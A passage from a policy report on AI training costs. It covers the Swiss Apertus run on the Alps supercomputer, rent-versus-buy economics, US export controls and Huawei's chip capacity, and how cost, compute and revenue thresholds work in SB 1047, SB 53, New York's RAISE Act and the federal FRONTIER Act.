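| A share of the machine, its running costs and CSCS's staff | Full-stack, without researchers or experiments | $8 million |
| The same chip-hours at $2 each | Rental | $18 million |

CSCS spent 10.3 million francs on energy in 2025, according to its *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*. CSCS's *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026) gives the limit on the centre's electricity supply as 11 megawatts. The centre therefore can't have used more than 96 gigawatt-hours that year, and must have paid at least 0.107 francs per kilowatt-hour. The low estimate of Apertus's electricity cost uses that price. The high estimate assigns Apertus 9.4% of the whole energy bill, because using 4,096 of the 10,752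 GH200 chips in Alps for 90 days takes up 9.4% of those chips' time in a year. That share is probably too high, since Alps also contains other kinds of chips.

The price of the machine is less certain. CSCS invested 99 million francs in 2023 and 2024, the two years before Alps went into full production. Even if all of it went on the GH200s, that is only about $11,500 per chip, compared with the $40,000 used in earlier examples. CSCS may have paid some of the bill in other years or negotiated a very low price. At $40,000 per chip, the run's share of the machine would be $10 million, and running costs and staff would bring the total to $15 million. That would close most of the gap between the public cost and the market rent.

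### The work behind the chip-hours

CSCS has 140 employees and spent 21.8 million francs on staff in 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes what some of them did for Apertus. CSCS had built Alps for many kinds of science, and problems appeared when thousands of chips had to work on one job for weeks. A bug in an Nvidia software library made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup. Another bug, in the Linux operating system, kept crashing individual machines until the engineers patched Nvidia's driver to get around it. Network traffic also slowed as jobs grew, and the engineers needed the suppliers' help to find the cause.

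A cloud company does much of this work for its customers and includes it in the rent. A state that buys chips has to hire people who can do it, and the $8 million for such staff assumes that a centre already employs them and shares them among many projects. That figure also excludes the universities' researchers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list a core team of 17 and nearly 70 other contributors. If the core team worked full time for a year at an assumed $150,000 each, their pay would add $2.6 million.

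### Which figure should another small state use?

The electricity figure applies only to a state that already has something like Alps and no other use for it. In Switzerland, physicists, chemists and climate scientists compete for computing time, which CSCS gives researchers for free. CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, said in Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer* that a publicly funded centre can't do commercial work because "subsidies don't scale". To train Apertus, CSCS therefore gave up three months of other science on over a third of its largest group of chips, rather than $18 million in rent.

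A state without a supercomputer could start from the $18 million rental cost, but it would need much more than that. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of Apertus released in October 2026. The project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, and its logged training runs used about 2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a budget based on the logged runs would be $4 million, although the project had $18 million of computing available.

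Total funding for the Swiss programme is probably the best guide. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that it started with over 10 million chip-hours and later received 20 million francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and laboratories that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL. With the chip-hours valued at rental prices, the total is about $45 million, not counting later grants of computing time and outside money. Many governments could afford that, but they would get a model in the class of Apertus, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones. A government that only wanted a capable model would do better to download one. The Swiss wanted control over the data, better coverage of small languages, and people who know how to train models.

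### Renting or buying

At $2 per chip-hour, a chip costs $17,500 a year to rent. Buying one costs perhaps $40,000 up front, plus about $5,100 a year if running costs and staff are as high as CSCS's. Renting becomes more expensive than buying after 3.2 years of continuous use, or after 2.1 years at the $2.74 per hour that EconoTimes reported for October 2026. A state should therefore rent if it wants to train one model, and buy if it plans to keep thousands of chips busy for most of a decade.

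Most small states would have to rent computing capacity from abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity in its data and China 15%. These shares are based on where the machines are, but customers anywhere can use many of them remotely.

A state that rents computing power abroad depends on the provider's prices and spare chips, and on relations between the two governments. Switzerland has some experience of the last of these through its share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to a European Union programme. In a dispute unrelated to computing, Switzerland walked away from talks with the EU on a general framework agreement. Schulthess told Swissinfo that the country could then no longer play its "full part" in the project.

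For a single model, this risk doesn't justify buying. A one-in-ten chance of losing a $45 million programme is an expected loss of $4.5 million, while 4,096 chips at $40,000 each would cost $164 million. The case for buying is stronger if hospitals or the armed forces rely on the model every day, because an interruption could cost far more than the rent. Buying also removes only part of the dependence, because the chips in Alps are American and their successors will be too unless Switzerland changes suppliers.

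### The price of a frontier-scale programme

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The up-front cost is about 460 times CSCS's total spending in 2025, and the yearly operating cost is 11 times that spending. The centre in Lugano could increase its electricity supply to at most 25 megawatts, a fortieth of a gigawatt.

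To combine the two costs, Epoch AI converts the purchase into yearly payments that include a return for investors. On its assumptions, $100 worth of servers costs $24 a year and $100 worth of buildings costs $13. The total is $8.5 billion a year. It would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A 90-day training run that used the whole site would account for $2.1 billion of the $8.5 billion.

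These are estimates for a large American company using power from the grid. A state might borrow more cheaply, which would lower the yearly cost, but it would still have to commit the $38 billion. It would also have to keep spending to keep pace with the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that matched the record on opening day would have a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later.

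A state could avoid the upfront cost by renting part of such a site, if the owner had spare capacity. But the largest sites mostly serve a few AI companies that booked capacity well in advance. A government that came later might have to outbid them, and $2 per chip-hour would then be too low an estimate of the price.

### When the seller refuses

A market rental price assumes a willing seller. The American government has deterred many sellers from supplying China, though the rules have loosened somewhat. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that since January, exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The exporter must show that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips. The buyer must have procedures for complying with the export rules and make the chips available for independent testing in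 the United States.

A Chinese developer that can't get a licence can use domestic chips, rent foreign ones, or buy smuggled ones.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). Huawei makes up for some of this gap by joining more chips together. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascends that outperforms Nvidia's equivalent because it has five times as many chips, each about a third as fast.

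The extra chips use more electricity, but China has plenty. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia needs about 2.1 kilowatts to provide as much computing as one H100, compared with the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the extra 0.7 kilowatts costs less than six cents an hour.

Software is a bigger handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them and accept higher costs when they can't. If weaker software halved utilization, a run on 910Cs would take 2.6 times as many chip-hours as on H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would raise the cost of the Apertus run from $18 million to $47 million, which a company with MiniMax's research budget could pay.

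Nobody outside Huawei seems to know what its computing costs to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 for the equivalent of one H100. That works out to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, the same as for an American site, so Epoch AI probably applied American costs to Horinger's power capacity. The true figure could be quite different. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. Hardware makes up most of the total cost, and Huawei doesn't pay another company's profit margin on its own chips.

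### More money doesn't always buy more chips

The shortage of chips is harder to overcome than their inefficiency. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. DeepSeek had the money for 160,000 Ascend chips, but Huawei could supply only about a tenth of them.

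Huawei can't freely expand chip production when buyers offer more money, because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

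When chips are scarce nationally, a Chinese developer that offers more money mostly takes them from other Chinese developers. The government can also redirect chips to a favoured project by decree. National scarcity therefore raises the price much more for an ordinary Chinese firm than for a project the state has decided to support.

Reports of faster Chinese chips do little to change this. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX outperformed the H200 on selected benchmark measures, but the results come from Iluvatar itself. Faster chips also help only those who can get enough of them.

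### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger shows how much Huawei has built despite the shortage. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity in November 2026 from satellite images. They worked out how much power each building could use from the number and size of its rooftop cooling units, then assumed it was filled with the chips Huawei was selling a few months before it opened. Their estimate was 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older chip, together equal to about 81,000 H100s.

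The Chinese data centre at Horinger has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites in Epoch AI's search seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will have less than 3% of it by then.

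China is therefore far from matching the largest American projects, but a fixed level of computing is much easier to reach. At 30% utilization, Horinger would need ten days to do as much computation as GPT-4's training required, and less than two days to do as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. If poor software halved the utilization, those times would double. But Huawei rents the site to many customers, so no single developer is likely to have all of it.

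### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers rent much of their computing capacity abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates in a study summarised by ServerNews that they have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign clouds. Rented foreign capacity accounts for 1 million of these, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million in foreign clouds. Chips designed in America would provide about 65% of the capacity.

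Under the export rules, a company that may not buy a chip can often still rent it from a data centre in another country, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, has pointed out. As long as the rules stay as they are, the company pays close to the market price. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the equivalent of a million H100s costs $17.5 billion a year. The company's greatest risk is a change of policy. Both institutes want the US government to tighten the rules on foreign clouds, and if that happened, a Chinese developer could lose its chips with little warning in the middle of a long training run.

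For a smuggled chip, the price has to cover the middlemen and the chance that customs officers will seize it:

cost per chip that arrives = price paid / (1 − chance of seizure)

Suppose a smuggler charges 50% more than the normal $40,000 and loses one chip in ten at the buyer's expense. Each chip that arrives costs the buyer about $67,000. The buyer also gets no warranty or help from Nvidia, and CSCS's experience suggests how much that help is worth in a large cluster. These numbers are invented because reliable prices for smuggled chips are scarce. Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses American chips, or how buyers get around the rules, unless it makes sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are.

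### Do export controls work?

The main argument for the controls is about quantity. Somala and Bye think the controls block the improvements that matter most to Huawei, making it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Huawei's output at a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A hundredfold increase would bring it to four times Nvidia's current output. CFR's better argument is that if the controls ended, three million H200s in one year would give China more computing than its own industry could produce before 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, that many would add roughly 65% to IFP's estimate of China's current capacity.

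There is also some evidence, reported in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

Critics point to the results. IFP estimates that America has about 16 times China's training capacity but that the best Chinese models lag by only 6.5 months, and it attributes much of this to distillation. Epoch AI's records show that the world's largest data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, a size that Horinger, in China, reached two years later. Chinese developers are thus much closer to the frontier in models than in computing capacity, probably because they can copy methods, train on American models' answers and rent American chips abroad.

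The controls also give China a reason to make the chips it can no longer buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. It also suggests that the shortage has encouraged developers to design models that need less computing. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies have changed the way they run models to get more out of the hardware they have. China can also retaliate. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume some sales to get Chinese shipments of essential materials moving again.

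Export controls have kept China from building anything like Colossus 2, and they limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. But the best Chinese models are no more than about half a year behind the best American ones. That gap can reasonably be called a success if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but it is only a short delay if the aim is to stop a second country from ever developing a particular dangerous ability.

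### When cost deters

Cost-based deterrence works differently from a shortage. A shortage stops an actor that would gladly pay. Deterrence requires the actor to decide that the model isn't worth its price, which happens when

avoidable cost + chance of penalty × penalty > chance of success × value of success

Only the cost the actor can still avoid belongs on the left, so sunk costs don't count.

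A hypothetical firm wants to do a 90-day training run on the invented 10,000-chip cluster described earlier. The cluster costs $400 million, can be resold for $250 million and uses $2.4 million of electricity during the run. The firm sees a 50% chance of producing a model worth $200 million, an expected value of $100 million. A government threatens a fine of $1.5 billion, which the firm has a 10% chance of having to pay.

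| The firm's position | Avoidable cost | Without the fine | With the fine (expected cost $150 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have to buy the cluster and resell it afterwards | $152 million | Holds back | Holds back |
| Can rent the cluster for 90 days | $43 million | Goes ahead | Holds back |
| Owns the cluster and has no other use for it | $2.4 million | Goes ahead | Holds back |

Expense alone stops only the firm that would have to buy. A tax that doubled the rent wouldn't stop the renter, since $86 million is still less than $100 million. The fine stops all three firms, but only if each has $1.5 billion to lose. A firm worth $200 million can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $20 million, and the renter and the owner would then go ahead. Penalties therefore work best on large, established companies, which are also the least deterred by expense because of their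 sunk costs.

### A rich state

A rich state can afford a one-gigawatt data centre if it considers the result important enough. Governments value military advantage, independence and prestige, which have no market price. If a government believes that a rival's lead in AI threatens its survival, doubling the $38 billion cost is unlikely to change its mind. Switzerland has not tried to build at that scale, but this is weak evidence that the cost deterred it, because it may expect little benefit from owning a frontier model when it can use other countries' models.

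Nobody can fine a state the way a court fines a company. Other states can impose sanctions, but these deter only if they depend on what the state does next. The present restrictions on China apply whether or not it trains a dangerous model, so it can't escape them by holding back. To deter a particular project, the United States would have to offer to relax the restrictions if China gave up the project, or threaten to tighten them if it went ahead. It would also need a way to find out which China had done. Otherwise, export controls can delay a Chinese project by limiting chips, but they give the Chinese government little reason to abandon it.

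The controls may even make China value success more, because a country that can't rely on buying chips or renting models from abroad has more to gain from being able to do without them.

### A small group

For a small group, the budget matters more than whether the benefits exceed the costs. A group with $1 million can't pay $18 million for a training run like Apertus's, however much it wants the model. If costs fall fourfold a year, it could afford the run after about two years. High prices delay such a group without anyone having to find it or guess its motives.

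A fine for unlicensed training would hardly deter a group that intends to kill many people, because its members already risk life in prison or death. A law could still affect the people the group needs to deal with, such as cloud companies, which have assets and reputations to protect and will refuse a suspicious customer if serving one could put them out of business. The customer checks that ChinaTalk and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy want for Chinese tenants could also work here, because a provider can easily notice several thousand chips rented for weeks. The checks would be much less useful against a group that downloaded an open-weight model, since the two or three servers it needs look like thousands of other small rentals.

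## Dollar thresholds in California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large cloud companies to check whether customers meant to train a powerful AI model, and developers of the most expensive models to run safety tests and get outside audits. The bill used the price of renting chips to decide which models were expensive enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York adopted a similar dollar test in a law in December 2025 and removed it three months later. Both states now use the amount of computing used to develop a model and the developer's revenue, while Congress is considering a bill that would also use spending.

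Lawmakers use such thresholds to pick out models that might be dangerous and to spare small companies from rules they can't afford to follow. A dollar figure is much better at sparing small companies than at picking out dangerous models.

### A rental price in the definition

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It required developers to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, not from what they actually paid.

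Using the rental cost of training was a sensible choice for a regulator, because developers who owned idle or cheap chips couldn't have reported a lower figure.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The dollar threshold was meant to protect smaller developers. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill's duties were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train and only the legislature could change that figure.

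### When the price of a chip-hour decides

Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, the arithmetic is:

operations per chip-hour = 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18

chip-hours = 10^26 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
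| $1.42 | $100 million |
| $1.50 | $105 million |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $119 million |
| $2.00 | $140 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $165 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $192 million |
| $3.00 | $211 million |

SB 1047 would not have covered the same model if renting a chip had cost less than about $1.42 an hour. H100 rents have stayed above that level in the past year, so at 40% utilization the bill would still have covered the model.

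The break-even price depends on how much work each chip does in an hour. The next table shows the price below which the same 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million.

| Chip and number format | Utilization | Chip-hours | Exempt below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | $1.07 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | $1.78 |
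| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 28 million | $3.56 |

Training in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one stores numbers less precisely and lets an H100 do about twice as many operations a second. SB 1047 counted every operation equally, so the switch would have halved the cost without changing the count. In practice the gain can be smaller. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic and got about 1.2 × 10^18 operations from each chip-hour, less than the rate assumed in the 16-bit example. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $162 million at $2 per chip-hour.

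Newer chips have a similar effect when their speed rises more than their rental price. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If it rented for twice as much, the training run in the example would cost $112 million when H100s rent for $2 an hour, and $95 million when they rent for $1.70.

A developer near the threshold could have changed its legal position without changing the model. At 50% utilization and the one-year contract price, a training run would have cost $95 million if it began in October 2025 and $132 million if it began in March 2026. The choice of price index also matters. The 8-bit run in the table costs $96 million based on completed H100 rentals in October 2026, but $124 million at the median advertised rate of $3.53. The bill required an "average" market price, "reasonably assessed by the developer", which would have left much open to dispute.

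Because the duties began before training, developers would also have had to make this estimate without knowing the run's exact utilization. A team that expected to use its chips unusually well would have been more likely to fall outside the rules than a less efficient competitor with the same model.

### Should the line move with chip prices?

Critics of the original SB 1047 objected that a fixed compute threshold would reach far beyond the leading companies as computing got cheaper, so legislators added the $100 million test. The test would have solved this problem. If computing per dollar keeps improving at Epoch AI's rate of 1.48-fold a year, the amount that $100 million buys will grow from 7 × 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^26 in five years. Inflation adjustments, due to begin in 2026, would have raised the threshold slightly more.

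Cheaper chips don't make a model safer. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. The dollar test would have exempted the later model while covering the earlier one.

Inside Global Tech explained that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the dollar threshold. The fixed dollar threshold would have made it hard to tighten the rules. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, lowering the compute threshold below 7 × 10^25 would have had no further effect, because models trained with less compute than that would have cost less than $100 million.

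### Cheap copies and small clusters

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The dollar figure hardly mattered, because at 40% utilization that many operations take 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 each. The total would have fallen below $10 million only if a chip-hour cost less than $0.48.

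The $10 million threshold mattered more for smaller modifications. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative", which remained partly the original developer's responsibility, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $14, the price of the s1 run, or even for the $294,000 DeepSeek spent on R1, did not meet that definition, though a court might still have treated it as the original model.

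The bill addressed cheap modifications by placing requirements on the original model's developer. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against unsafe modifications, however little they cost, and describe how it would test for them. These requirements could have influenced a decision to release the weights.

The customer checks also had a gap. They applied only to clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. But 30,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in 98 days at 40% utilization, so someone could have rented a cluster of that size and trained a covered model without the provider having to run the checks.

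### From the model's cost to the company's revenue

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill focused on a model's size and cost instead of the risk from how people used it. He argued that it would have exempted small models in dangerous settings while burdening large ones in harmless settings. Evo 2 supports his point about small models, because a more hazardous biological model of the same size would also have been far below the bill's threshold.

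Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, the law that supplied this report's definition of a dangerous model. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "commonsense guardrails". SB 53 keeps the size threshold of 10^26 operations but has no test of what the model cost. Its duties are also lighter, since it mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

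Lawmakers switched to revenue thresholds to protect small companies. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, explicitly to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final law raised it to $500 million. Companies below the threshold must still publish basic information about each frontier model they release, and those above it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

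New York made the same change in a few months. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, with the amended version of March 2026. The original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as any model distilled from one of these. Its duties applied to "large developers", which had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total.

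The $5 million test could matter only for distilled models, because any other frontier model already had to cost over $100 million. It would have applied to few followers. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in the year Denain and Wu studied, so even if all its models had counted as distilled, it would have needed about three years at that rate to reach $100 million. The distillation rule would mostly have applied to leading companies that distil their own large models into small ones.

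The amendment removed the dollar and distillation tests and adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a requirement for yearly independent audits. The new version takes effect in January 2027.

Maximum fines have also fallen. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 set the maximum for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For a model whose final training run cost $140 million, that could have been between $17 million and $140 million, depending on whether total computing came to 1.2 or 10 times the final run. New York first set a fixed maximum of $10 million, then cut it to $1 million, which is also California's limit. A single $1 million fine would add less than 1% to the cost of going ahead with a $140 million run.

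### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should stop basing their rules on models at all. One of their sample definitions would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

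Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds first because no research has shown that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. SB 1047's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But one of OpenAI's next important models was o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. It was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect more cases like this as developers rely less on pre-training and more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. It is also hard to say which operations count as training, a problem that European regulators have had to face.

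They add that some risks come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system, and neither danger depends on how much computing was used to train any one model. A rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would have a worse flaw, because developers could avoid it by not looking for the danger.

A company could easily try to evade a spending test by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. SB 53 already counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines by direct or indirect control.

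They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That is plausible if the same few companies stay in the lead, but their spending has not been stable. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and by 2026 its commitments for all computing were around $50 billion. A threshold of $1 billion a year will cover more and more companies if the budgets of those behind the leaders also grow.

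For now, that threshold separates the leading developers from the rest fairly well. MiniMax spent $253 million on research in 2025, and Z.ai's research computing that year probably cost less than $400 million. The threshold suits a law meant to give early warning of new dangers, since the developers with the largest budgets tend to encounter them first. It is much less useful for identifying everyone who could build a dangerous model, because Z.ai was only six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber abilities in October 2026.

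### The federal bills

Congress has moved towards combining the tests. A June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act applied even its basic rules only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that heavier duties began at $500 million a year. A company with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without being subject to the draft's rules.

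The FRONTIER Act closes that gap at the bottom. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates it to 23 July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on each model and on serious incidents |
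| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators.

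The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money a developer has "paid or incurred", whether the developer records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. If a developer buys the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster for AI development, all $400 million counts at once. Under four-year depreciation, its accounts would show only $300 million in expenses after three years. Renting the same chips for three years at $2 an hour would count as $526 million.

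To spend $1 billion on hardware alone, a developer would have to buy 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, or rent 19,000 for the full three years. One frontier model might reach $1 billion if the bill counted the research behind it. If the final training run costs $140 million and takes 10% to 25% of research computing, all of that computing would cost $560 million to $1.4 billion, before salaries.

The 36-month window can make an incumbent seem smaller than it is. Purchases more than three years old drop out of the count, so a company that keeps training on old chips it owns reports little except staff, power and other current costs. Its reported spending would then be close to its marginal cost. This is unlikely to help the leading companies, which keep buying and renting new chips, but it might help a laboratory that is content to stay behind the frontier.

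A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better chips and training methods. Both make a given ability cheaper to reach, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds, but the bill allows the under secretary only to raise them. If 10^26 operations proved too high a threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if its developer had crossed that threshold. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for catastrophic risk, including those in SB 53 and RAISE.

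These are the terms of the July bill. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan announced a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### David Sacks and the 10^25 line

A bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October would set the line ten times lower. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked it in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

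He is partly right about cost. At 40% utilization, 10^25 operations take 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If chips improve 1.48-fold a year and nothing else changes, the price will fall to $2 million in five years. Epoch AI has already identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most start-ups use or adapt models that others have trained and have no reason to spend even $2 million on training their own.

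A model that is cheap to train compared with the leading models can still be close to them in ability. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro is only a few months behind the best models on reasoning tests. Pre-training it took just under 10^25 operations. Post-training may have taken the total past 10^25, but it is probably still far below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

A law could address Sacks's concern about start-ups without a high compute threshold. It could require a short report on each model trained with at least 10^25 operations and reserve audits and other expensive duties for companies with large budgets, much as the FRONTIER Act does above its basic tier.

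### Whom each test misses

The table applies four of these tests to hypothetical developers. For SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it shows whether each developer would face the heavier duties for large companies.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | $1 billion a year on AI research | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firm with no revenue spends $2 billion in a year and trains a 10^26 model for $140 million | Yes | No | Yes | No |
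| Company with $1 billion in yearly revenue spends $250 million a year on AI and trains the same model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same company when cheaper chips cut the run to $90 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Follower with $100 million in yearly revenue spends $250 million a year and distils a 10^25 model | No | No | No | No |
| Government laboratory with no revenue spends $2 billion a year and trains a 10^26 model | No | No | Only if the law covers governments | No |

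Revenue is a poor guide to what a new firm can build, because the firm can buy chips with investors' money long before it has many customers. DeepSeek would fall far below California's $500 million revenue threshold even if it spent all of the $21 billion it raised on training a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's large tier would fit it better, since DeepSeek already has more than $50 million in revenue and could easily pass $1 billion in spending by building its planned data centre. A firm that spent the same amount but had no revenue would stay in the basic tier.

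Most of these tests do not cover government laboratories. SB 1047 applied only to nongovernmental organisations, and RAISE exempts New York universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. California and New York could not regulate a foreign government's laboratory, whatever it spent. An American law can affect such a laboratory only through the companies that sell or rent it chips.

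Followers with cheap models are the hardest to cover. A lower compute threshold would catch some of them, but no threshold based on a developer's own computing or spending will catch someone who distils a narrow skill for $3,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on owning and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of the most capable models.

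## The EU AI Act: which computing counts towards the threshold

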